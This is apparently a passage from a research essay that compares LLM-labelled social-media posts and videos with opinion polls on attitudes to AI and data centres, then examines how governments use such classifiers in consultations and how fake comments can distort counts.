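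They also sorted the tweets by subject, expecting a stronger match once they had removed the irrelevant ones. The correlation with the index was only 0.17 for tweets about news and politics, and −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs. Job advertisements matched best, at 0.71. Advertisements might conceivably follow the economy, but their correlation fell to −0.24 under the other formula, so the match was probably a coincidence.

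The original settings also gave very different results from year to year:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

If Twitter had gradually changed, the match should have faded gradually. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there had probably never been a real relationship.

Averaging posts over 30 days makes a chance match with survey results more likely. Two years of daily data contain about 730 points, but only about 24 separate 30-day periods. Consumer confidence mostly fell and then recovered during those two years, so any other series with a similar dip would match it well. Researchers who also try many averaging periods and time lags are more likely to find a good fit by chance.

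To reduce this problem, Conrad and colleagues counted how often the two lines moved in the same direction, which should happen about half the time by chance. The lines did so 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week. From month to month, the figure was 70% if each month started on the 1st but 61% if it started on the 2nd, and a real relationship shouldn't depend on that choice.

Conrad and colleagues also describe an index based on tweets containing words such as "fired" and "axed", which tracked unemployment insurance claims from 2011 until mid-2014. The two then diverged and had not matched again when they wrote. A dashboard based on online posts may therefore stop matching a poll after three years of agreement, and its operators won't notice unless somebody keeps running the poll.

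### A language model and a weekly mood poll

These studies used word lists or early classifiers, so a newer method might do better. Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, trained a language model on tweets and then gave it the pollster's own question. They followed 21,576 British Twitter users for 35 weeks, from November 2019 to June 2020:

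1. They divided the tweets by week, about 385,000 in an average week.
2. For each week, they trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B, an open model, so that the model's language resembled that week's tweets.
3. They gave each weekly version a question from the pollster YouGov about people's mood in the past week, and recorded how probable the model made answers such as "happy" and "scared".
4. They compared the changes in these probabilities with YouGov's weekly surveys of about 2,000 British adults.

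Tweets and survey answers matched closely for "scared", "happy", "sad", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic". Fear peaked in both around 23 March 2020, when the government announced the first lockdown. Around 1 June, when the government relaxed some of the rules, fear peaked again in the tweets but not in the survey. The researchers suggest that worried people may have been more active on Twitter then.

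The model's estimate of optimism had a strong negative correlation with YouGov's survey results, tending to rise when fewer people said they were optimistic. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled tweets had the same problem. This suggests that people express optimism differently on Twitter and in surveys, and a better model may not solve that. The difference is also a reason to doubt that the optimism Wass and colleagues found in 84% of posts about AI in health reflects how people felt.

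The good results have limits too, partly because one enormous event dominated the 35 weeks, much as the financial crisis dominated 2008 and 2009. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the weeks, which treats them as independent, although people's mood in one week resembles their mood in the next. The test therefore probably understates how likely such matches were to arise by chance. The method also tracks only changes, so it can't show what share of people were scared.

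Its results on opinions, which are closer to attitudes to AI, rest on less evidence. Disapproval of the government matched the weekly polls well. Views of the National Health Service and of Boris Johnson's performance as prime minister matched moderately, with only nine monthly polls to compare.

### Judging the person instead of the post

A single tweet contains little evidence about its author, so some researchers use many of a person's posts. Bhattacharya and colleagues support this approach, arguing that stance belongs to people and that researchers mostly label messages because information about users is harder to get.

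Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *POLITISKY24*, classified the views of 8,467 politically active Bluesky users on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each user. For each candidate, a search program picked the five posts that seemed most favourable and the five that seemed most hostile, and an LLM used these to label the user as for, against or neither. The labels were 81% accurate when checked against the judgement of three experts who had read the users' posts. If a user's posts differed from their private views, the experts and the model would make the same mistake.

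Other researchers have compared models' estimates with what people report about themselves. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested models on 3,511 members of a debating site who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. Reddit users don't usually state a party, so the researchers inferred it from their activity in r/Conservative and r/democrats, and five people checked the labels by reading comments. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) came closer to the design of Joseph and colleagues. It compared models' estimates of political orientation with the answers of survey participants who had shared their Twitter accounts.

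A person's party is probably easier to infer than their opinion about AI, because party shapes what people post on many subjects. Samples of only Republicans and Democrats also leave out the undecided, whom Joseph and colleagues' coders could not detect.

In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used an LLM to turn social media accounts into survey-like records for the 2020 US election, and reported that its labels tended to agree with those of human raters. Cerina tested the related PoSSUM method against the 2024 results, which is a stronger test of the totals but not of the individual labels. Mislabelled voters can cancel out in an evenly split state but pull the total towards 50–50 in a lopsided one. PoSSUM's errors were largest in uncompetitive states, though Cerina attributes this mainly to the statistical model that combined the labels.

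PoSSUM's prompt required the LLM to choose an answer in every category, with a score for how speculative it was, and the final analysis included highly speculative answers. If a dashboard of attitudes to AI did this, it would assign opinions to people who had never mentioned the subject, based on what similar people seemed to think. Its chart would have no gaps, and readers couldn't tell how much of it was guesswork.

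Longer histories can also mislead because old posts may no longer indicate the same views. Joseph and colleagues mention someone who, early in the pandemic, retweeted a message in favour of masks from Rick Scott, a US senator. Within months, Scott was posting messages both for and against masks, so a retweet of him no longer indicated the same view. Similarly, critics of an AI company could stop following it or start working for it.

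Li (2026), a doctoral researcher in survey methodology at the University of Michigan, interprets such mismatches differently. Li finds that participation on social media is selective and driven by events, and that platforms behave like separate publics. Li therefore treats posts as a measure of political expression rather than a poor substitute for a survey. On that view, a surge of angry posts about an AI product is evidence of what moved people to post, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more people are angry.

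Repeating Joseph and colleagues' study for AI would be expensive. Their 15,160 accounts came from roughly 108,000 respondents, of whom only 1,338 had tweeted about vaccines. If people posted about AI at the same rate, finding 400 of them would require a survey of about 32,000 people. Conrad and colleagues suggest a cheaper design, surveying people who have already posted on the subject and putting the same questions to a representative sample of the public. For AI, researchers could compare each poster's answers with a label based on their posts, which would show how far posts misrepresent the people who write them. They could then compare the posters' answers with the representative sample's to see how far posters differ from the public.

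## Do online measures of opinion about AI agree with polls?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who post about AI, so researchers can only compare totals from posts with totals from polls. The two disagree on AI in general. Videos that embrace AI outnumber videos that attack it, but in recent polls more Americans are negative about AI than positive. Posts and polls agree well on data centres.

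### 25,000 videos

The newsletter Free Systems published *Memes > Doom* in June 2026. The team collected about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with over two billion views in all, by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI. They turned the speech into text with Whisper, a transcription program. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then sorted the videos in three passes:

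1. The first pass removed irrelevant videos and gave the rest a stance.
2. The second checked each stance under stricter rules that put precision first, with a confidence score.
3. The third gave each video a topic from a fixed list.

The team set the cut-offs by checking samples by hand but published no recall, precision or kappa. They also didn't explain how the judges handled videos with little speech, such as clips of AI-generated dancing animals, which are among the most popular.

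Videos adopting AI outnumbered videos resisting it by about 3 to 1. The topics on each side were:

| Adopting AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
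| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

These shares are weighted by views. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or do comparable permanent damage, makes up about 2% of the whole collection if the 3 to 1 ratio also holds by views. Many of the popular videos about it repeat warnings from famous figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The videos about jobs are more personal and often name someone to blame. On TikTok, they tend to concern manual and service work more than office work.

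After watching many of the videos, the team renamed the two sides from "positive" and "negative" to "adopters" and "resisters". Someone who posts a dancing panda or a tip for writing job applications is using AI, but that is weak evidence of whether they think it is good for society. The team therefore warns that the ratio doesn't show that people feel positive about AI overall.

A reader of the article similarly objected that it counts AI-generated memes as favourable when they show only that people make things with AI. If there are 75 adopting videos and 25 resisting ones, with the topic shares above, removing the memes and effects leaves about 43 adopting videos and lowers the ratio from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Removing the creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3 to 1. Most of the lead therefore comes from videos that show what AI can make.

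### What the polls found

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In May, the Bentley-Gallup survey asked whether AI does more harm than good, and 39% chose more harm, 9% more good and 52% equal amounts of each (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

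*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares these two polls with three others. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five polls. In the newest, which Ipsos ran in October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

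Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, asked people about their own day-to-day lives. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the country as a whole and broke the answers down by how often people use AI.

| Source | Date | Population | Question or target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memes > Doom* | 2026 | About 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos | Whether the video adopts or resists AI | About 3 adopting to 1 resisting |
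| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023 | 3.8 million tweets | ChatGPT and its impact | 31% positive, 18% negative |
| Pew Research Center | 12–18 December 2022 | US adults | Increased use of AI in daily life | 15% more excited, 38% more concerned |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Same question | 9% more excited, 52% more concerned |
| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 US adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | 9% more good, 39% more harm |
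| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 34% more good, 55% more harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 18% positive, 39% negative |

The tweets and the December 2022 poll come from the same weeks. Favourable tweets outnumbered hostile ones by 1.7 to 1, while in the poll concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by 2.5 to 1. The comparison is rough, because the tweets came from many countries and were about one new product, but it suggests that the gap between posts and polls has existed since ChatGPT's release.

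### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Posts and polls can also be compared over time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. A program first found recurring topics in the posts without a preset list. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then judged three times whether each post fitted each of 86 topics, and the study kept the majority answer.

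| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, legal or copyright concerns | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |

The fall in ethical and legal concerns and the rise in privacy concerns are statistically significant. The fall in talk of societal collapse is not significant after the team corrects for testing 86 topics. The four shares add up to 9.5% at the start and 9.0% at the end, counting some posts more than once because a post can fit several topics. Discussion of risk seems to have shifted between topics more than it shrank. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% to 24%.

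Dai and colleagues interpret the decline of several topics as "domestication", the process by which a strange new technology becomes ordinary. People tend to post about what is new or emotionally charged. Someone who worried about copyright in 2023 may still worry but see no reason to write about it again.

The shares also depend on what else people are posting. The forum averaged 125 posts a day over the three years but 700 a day in the week after GPT-5 came out. If two posts a day were about societal collapse throughout, their share would fall from 1.6% to 0.3% in that week. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general but point out that the long-run trends they found don't follow changes in the number of posts.

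The labels record topics, not stances, so a post that mocks fears of collapse counts the same as one that expresses them. The model was also instructed to answer "no" when uncertain, which probably makes the shares too low.

Polls disagree about the trend in concern about AI, so these falling shares can't simply be contrasted with rising concern. Pew found that the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup found that the share expecting more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, after the Reddit collection had ended. For most of the period that the Reddit study covers, Pew's measure was flat and Gallup's was falling.

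### Why the totals differ

Posts and polls may disagree because they measure different things. Many of the videos record what people do with AI, and Americans increasingly use AI even though they distrust it. Quinnipiac University polls found that the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. An increase in videos of people adopting AI would fit both trends.

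People who post may also differ from the public, but age can't explain why their videos are friendlier to AI. TikTok and YouTube creators are probably younger than average, and young adults are especially negative about AI. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 expect AI to do more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. If creators shared the views of their age group, their videos would be more negative about AI than the public is.

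How much people use AI explains more of the difference. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were 54% negative and 9% positive about its impact on the country. Those who had used it many times or almost every day were 29% negative and 29% positive. Even if every video came from a heavy user, the expected ratio of positive to negative videos would be about 1 to 1, so heavy use accounts for only part of the difference.

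Nationality could explain some of the remaining difference. *Memes > Doom* treats the videos as evidence about Americans but describes no filter by country, and people elsewhere are often more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 59% of people surveyed worldwide in 2025 thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks.

Online posts can heavily overrepresent people with strong feelings. OpenAI researchers estimated that messages about companionship or emotional matters made up 1.9% of ChatGPT use. In the week after GPT-5 replaced a model that many people had grown attached to, Dai and colleagues found that emotional attachment or support featured in at least 30.5% of the complaints they examined on r/ChatGPT. Emotional uses can therefore be about 16 times as prominent in complaints as in overall use. Strong feeling made these complaints more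 visible, and enthusiasm could do the same for videos.

The total can also shift over time because the mix of people posting changes, as Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue happened when sceptics joined the early discussion of ChatGPT.

One reader of *Memes > Doom* objected that "views aren't endorsement", since platforms recommend AI videos to people who never asked for them, and people watch things they hate. The same reader suggested that the ratio may reflect what it pays to produce. AI makes videos cheap, so enthusiasts can publish more of them. Reporting the ratio separately by videos, creators and views would show how much of it comes from prolific or popular accounts.

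Label error alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the polls. Suppose the videos really split 52 hostile to 9 favourable, like the Pew respondents who leaned one way. To report 3 to 1 in favour, the judges would have had to label 71% of the resisting videos as adopting, even if they labelled every adopting video correctly. If the split were Quinnipiac's milder 55 to 34, they would still have had to mislabel 60% of the resisting videos. The team would surely have noticed that many errors when they checked samples by hand.

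Smaller errors could still inflate the ratio. If the strict second pass kept 80% of the adopting videos but only 50% of the resisting ones, perhaps because resisters are more sarcastic, the true ratio would be about 1.9 to 1. The keywords are a greater worry. The team searched separately for words linked to positive and negative feelings, so a longer list of positive words would turn up more adopting videos, and checking the labels would not reveal this.

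The evidence rules out age and makes label error very unlikely as the main cause. It supports a difference in what is measured, since most of the lead disappears when memes and creative tools are excluded. It can't separate the effects of keen creators, easy production, recommendation systems and keywords. Separating those would require the keyword list, counts by creator, and a survey of the creators, like Joseph and colleagues' survey of Twitter users.

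### Polls depend on the question

Polls are an imperfect standard too, because they can disagree with each other. In 2025, Ipsos found that 42% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% thought the reverse. That year, Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* investigates why the polls differ.

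Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and Pew asked about feelings. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Some had pictured ChatGPT, and others search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. Their answers depended even more on whether they had considered society:

| What respondents considered | Share of respondents | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
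|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

The favourable answers in the first row resemble the videos, which are largely about personal use. But personal use doesn't fully explain those answers, because the Quinnipiac question was also about people's day-to-day lives, and a clear majority expected more harm than good. Respondents to that question had to make a prediction, which may have brought job losses to mind.

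Second Raven's design also can't show that thinking about society changes people's answers. Respondents weren't assigned to either way of thinking, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society when the interviewer asked. The same question produced 20% disagreement in this sample and 41% in the Ipsos poll, so something other than wording makes a large difference, perhaps the sample or how the two firms handled undecided people.

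Offering a middle option also changes the result. Gallup offered one, and 52% chose it, while 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. Quinnipiac didn't, and 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. Harm therefore led good by more than 4 to 1 in Gallup's poll, but by 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ slightly, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when pressed. Whether an LLM judge is given a "neutral" label could have a similar effect on a chart of posts.

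Questions that force people to choose between concern and excitement don't show how many feel both. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two separately, 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

About a fifth of the people in that poll said they knew hardly anything about AI, so their answers to questions about "guardrails" or "autonomous AI agents" may not mean much. Pew's 2021 question began by defining "artificial intelligence computer programs" and mentioned recognising speech and pictures. Later versions just use the term "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend, although the 2021 wording may have made people think of milder uses.

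The same people's answers also vary from one survey to the next. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's impact on the US had a correlation of 0.64. If random noise caused all of the inconsistency, even a perfect measure of each person's attitude would have a correlation of only about √0.64 = 0.8 with either answer. Some people did change their minds, so the real limit is probably higher, but a classifier is still unlikely to match survey answers perfectly.

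Still, most of the US polls lean negative. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from September in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The size of the negative lead depends on the wording, and with the 2025 Ipsos question there was no lead. Of these US polls on AI in general, only Second Raven's was clearly positive, with 50% agreeing that benefits outweigh drawbacks and 20% disagreeing. That ratio of 2.5 to 1 is close to the one in the videos.

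### Worry about extinction

The widest gap between posts and polls is on extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). But existential risk was the topic of only 8% of the resisting videos, and only 1.3% of posts on r/ChatGPT in April 2025 were about societal collapse or existential threats.

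These figures are compatible because the poll measures how people respond when someone raises the danger, while the posts measure how often they raise it themselves. Telling an interviewer that you are "somewhat concerned" takes much less effort than making a video, and many people who would say it probably go months without thinking about extinction. Timing may also contribute to the difference, since the poll followed well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents, and the videos are from earlier in the year.

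When the same poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That fits the videos, in which deepfakes and misinformation take up more than twice as large a share as existential risk. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" would be the closest equivalent to unprompted posts, because respondents would have to think of extinction themselves.

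Neither measure alone shows how much people care. A politician who relied on the 73% might expect the risk of extinction to decide how people vote, while one who relied on the 8% might conclude that the public doesn't mind the risk. Prompted concern is better evidence of whether people would support action on extinction, while unprompted posts better indicate whether they would demand it.

### Where posts and polls agree

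Data centres are the clearest case of agreement. Hostile posts outnumbered favourable ones by 2.6 to 1 in the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, and two polls asked about building a data centre in the respondent's own area:

| Source | Against | In favour | Share against, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyama and colleagues, Reddit posts | 31% | 12% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
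| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 65% | 24% | 73% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |

The first three rows are this close partly by luck. Reasonable changes to the Reddit codebook would move the 72% to anywhere between about 63% and 79%. The posts also concern data centres in general and cover a much longer period. But the agreement on direction is solid, plausibly because "data centre" means roughly the same thing to everyone, and a post and a poll answer both express a position on whether to build one.

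Posts and polls also agree on some of the reasons for opposition. Quinnipiac gave opponents three reasons to choose from, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Water and electricity were also the largest group of arguments on Reddit. The second largest, secrecy and contested approvals, wasn't on Quinnipiac's list, so respondents couldn't choose it. One of the best uses of posts is to find reasons that a pollster didn't think of.

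Not every poll shows opposition to data centres. Koyama and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, a maker of cooling equipment for data centres, in which 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. Even where polls and videos agree on the direction of opinion, they differ in how prominent the issue is. Most Americans oppose a local data centre when asked, but energy and data centres account for only 6% of the resisting videos.

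### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested a classifier of attitudes to AI risk against a survey of the same population in the same period. The nearest attempt may be *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), which compares the opinions of AI agents on a proposed data centre with a poll by Heatmap News. The paper calls a direct numerical comparison inappropriate because the populations and questions differed. The agents were also simulations, so even a close match would not show whether opinions in online posts agree with polls.

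A proper test needs a question on which opinion has changed. Pew's main figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, so a classifier that always gave 51% would match it to within a point. Opposition to local data centres is a much better question to use. It rose by about 12 points in four months, and by about the same amount among people the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice, so a change in who was surveyed can't explain the rise. Over the same months, expectations of AI's overall impact on the country barely changed.

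Researchers could collect Americans' posts about local data centres from the two interview periods and check whether the share of hostile posts among those taking a side rose from about 70% to 81%. They would need roughly 240 posts that take a side in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If 43% of posts take a side, as on Reddit, they would have to label about 550 posts per period. The data-centre study kept about nine posts a week, or around 40 per period, so the researchers would have to include comments or collect from several platforms.

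## What goes wrong when policy relies on these dashboards?

Until someone runs that test, a government that treated a dashboard of online posts as public opinion about AI would not know how inaccurate the dashboard was. No government appears to have said that it sets AI policy this way, but several use similar tools for related work, and in Canada the results fed into a national AI strategy.

### What governments do now

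During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) built a platform called EARS, which showed health officials what people were discussing in public online forums. *An Adaptive Digital Intelligence System to Support Infodemic Management* (White, Cabalero and colleagues) describes adding languages to the platform in response to users' needs. According to Purnat, who worked on EARS, earlier tools for analysing social media mostly served companies' marketing and sales. WHO wanted officials to notice rising topics and unanswered questions early, so that they could publish reliable information. They could do this without knowing what share of the public held any view.

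The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses LLMs to catalogue more than 17,000 incidents, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The monitor collects these incidents from news outlets, so it tracks reported events rather than opinions.

Governments also use LLMs to sort replies to public consultations, which invite comments on a plan. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 replies. Its AI team built a tool called Consult, which proposes a list of themes for officials to edit and then assigns each reply to one or more themes. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* used Microsoft Copilot to help summarise online submissions.

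Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), came closest to using a classifier to guide AI policy. In October 2025 it asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. About 11,300 people and organisations sent 64,600 answers, and ISED used four LLMs to sort them by theme and sentiment. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) states that the submissions will "help guide policy decisions". The strategy, published in June 2026, emphasises education and business adoption of AI and promises to protect workers and children, according to Baxter's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). It is unclear how much the sorted answers influenced the strategy. The news site BetaKit asked how the government had weighted them, but the minister's office did not comment on that (*We ran the numbers on Canada's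 AI consultation*).

Most of the cases below are consultations, because governments document them far better than anyone documents dashboards, and the labelling and counting are much the same. Unlike most people who post on Reddit, though, people who answer a consultation are knowingly addressing the government.

### Why researchers recommend monitoring

Rowe and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, make the fullest case for monitoring online posts. They searched Reddit for posts about harm from AI and found that some events showed up within days, while experts can take months or years to revise their lists of AI risks. Posts by people grieving for an AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model. A program that reads posts can also be rerun on new data with little effort.

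Posts can also contain concerns that nobody thought to ask about. Rowe and colleagues found that none of the expert lists they reviewed included anything like grief for a discontinued AI companion. They also argue that posts cover people whom a company's own logs miss, such as patients whose doctor typed their details into a chatbot.

Other researchers have suggested that policymakers use this kind of analysis, including in the data-centre and health-AI studies described earlier. Its main attraction for consultations is that it saves labour. In a trial of Consult, officials took a median of 23 seconds to check the tool's labels on a reply. If officials don't use an imperfect tool, they may not get a summary until after the decision is made.

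### False alarms and false calm

An error in a chart can lead officials to respond to a change that never happened or to miss a real one. Suppose a labour ministry promises to review its rules on automated hiring once 27% of posts express worry about losing jobs to AI. In the earlier examples of changing error rates, jokes about robot colleagues lifted the chart to 28% while the true share stayed at 20%, so the ministry would begin a review although worry had not increased. New slang held the chart at 25% while the true share rose to 30%, so the ministry would not begin a review although the true share had passed 27%.

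The trial of Consult shows both kinds of error in real replies. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on replies to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked the themes the tool had assigned and changed those they thought wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the replies, and the tool's average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two people's labels had an F1 of 0.81 when compared with each other.

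The 0.76 figure may overstate how well the tool performs, because the reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own. People tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable.

For one question, the counts for the three commonest themes were:

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The tool and the reviewers ranked the top two themes on this question in opposite order, so ministers with time for only one complaint would have dealt with A under the tool's ranking and B under the reviewers'. Makinson and colleagues describe such differences as having minimal effect on the rankings, since no theme on this question moved more than one place. But on four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

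The tool also missed reasons that weren't on its list. It labelled replies "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used that label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had recorded people with a reason as having none. Some of the gap came from the reviewers, who occasionally chose "Other" by mistake or used it for replies that were simply negative. They also thought most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the tool produced and then trimmed. Still, an official who read only the tool's totals would have seen almost no sign that the public was raising new points.

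The UK government says officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts replies into them. Reviewers in the trial hoped to check only a share of the replies once they had more confidence in the tool. That could work if they chose the replies at random and kept counting how often they needed "Other".

### Loud groups and majorities

Labelling errors cannot explain the results of the UK's consultation on AI and copyright, because no machine labelled anything. The government had proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. After complaints, it promised that humans would read every reply, and about 80 officials did so. Of those who used the online survey, 88% wanted AI developers to need a licence in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option, as DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. (DSIT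 is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

More than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 replies followed templates that interested organisations had handed out, but these replies can't account for the majority in favour of licensing. Even if all 3,000 came through the online survey and favoured licensing, removing them would lower support only from 88% to about 83%.

Who replied matters much more. DSIT notes that the result partly reflects the large number of replies from creators and the creative industries. Most technology companies that replied favoured one of the two options that would let developers train without a licence. A representative poll might also have found strong support for licensing, but the 88% figure is poor evidence of public support, however carefully officials read the replies.

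In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option, citing "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in the AI sector and abroad, according to the Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026). This was a reasonable use of the replies. Creators had a direct stake in the decision, their objections raised points that the government had to answer, and DSIT published the warning about who had responded. A trend line on a dashboard usually reaches a minister without such a warning.

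Canada's respondents were unrepresentative in other ways. Of the 1,860 who gave a sector, 35% worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. Of the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% named Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. Law professor Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines, like the 30 days ISED allowed, favour people with time and resources.

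A concern can be valid even if few people raise it. Some of the posts Rowe and colleagues collected came from people who reported being targeted with "revenge porn" after a widely used AI tool began letting users remove people's clothing in photos. A government can act on these reports without a majority, but it needs to know how many people have been affected, and post counts are a poor measure of that.

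### When people inflate the count

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on a plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports:

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
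|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | more than 8.5 million | for repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | against repeal |
| Unidentified, many with addresses outside the US | more than 1.6 million | against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. According to its internal documents, it aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The firms it hired copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties.

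A perfect stance classifier would have labelled all of these comments correctly, because each one stated its position, but the total would still have been nearly useless. About 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so measured opposition would have been between 42% and 61% whatever the 4 million or so real commenters thought. The FCC did repeal the rules, but the Attorney General's figures don't show whether the volume of comments influenced that decision.

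Dashboards of posts are cheaper to manipulate because it takes fewer fake posts to change the result. Suppose a dashboard counts 2,000 posts a week about an AI bill, half of them in favour. Adding 500 fake posts in favour would raise measured support to 60% and cost about $250 at the 2017 price. Accounts convincing enough to pass a bot filter would cost more, but even at ten times the price, the campaign would be well within a trade association's budget.

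Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught the 2017 campaign because it was crude, and warned that AI would be able to generate genuine-seeming comments in bulk. Current language models can easily give every fake comment its own wording, so searching for near-identical text will now catch only careless campaigns.

Honest people also change their behaviour when their views are being counted. The organisations that handed out templates in the copyright consultation did nothing wrong, and their supporters presumably agreed with what they sent. If ministers started quoting a weekly chart of posts about AI, lobby groups on every side would have good reason to ask their members to post each week, and the chart would then partly measure how well each group was organised.

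### When the question settles the answer

Many of ISED's 26 questions assumed that Canada should adopt more AI. One asked where "the greatest potential for impactful AI adoption" lay. Another, about Canadian AI companies, asked "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three questions concerned safe systems and public trust, and none asked whether adoption should speed up.

ISED's conclusions reflected the questions it asked. It wrote that "opinion was clear that scaling domestic champions requires tailored growth supports", but the questions gave people who thought the companies should receive no help no natural place to say so. Such people seem to have said so anyway, since ISED reports elsewhere that "skepticism runs deep" on the same subject. ISED left that scepticism out of its conclusion.

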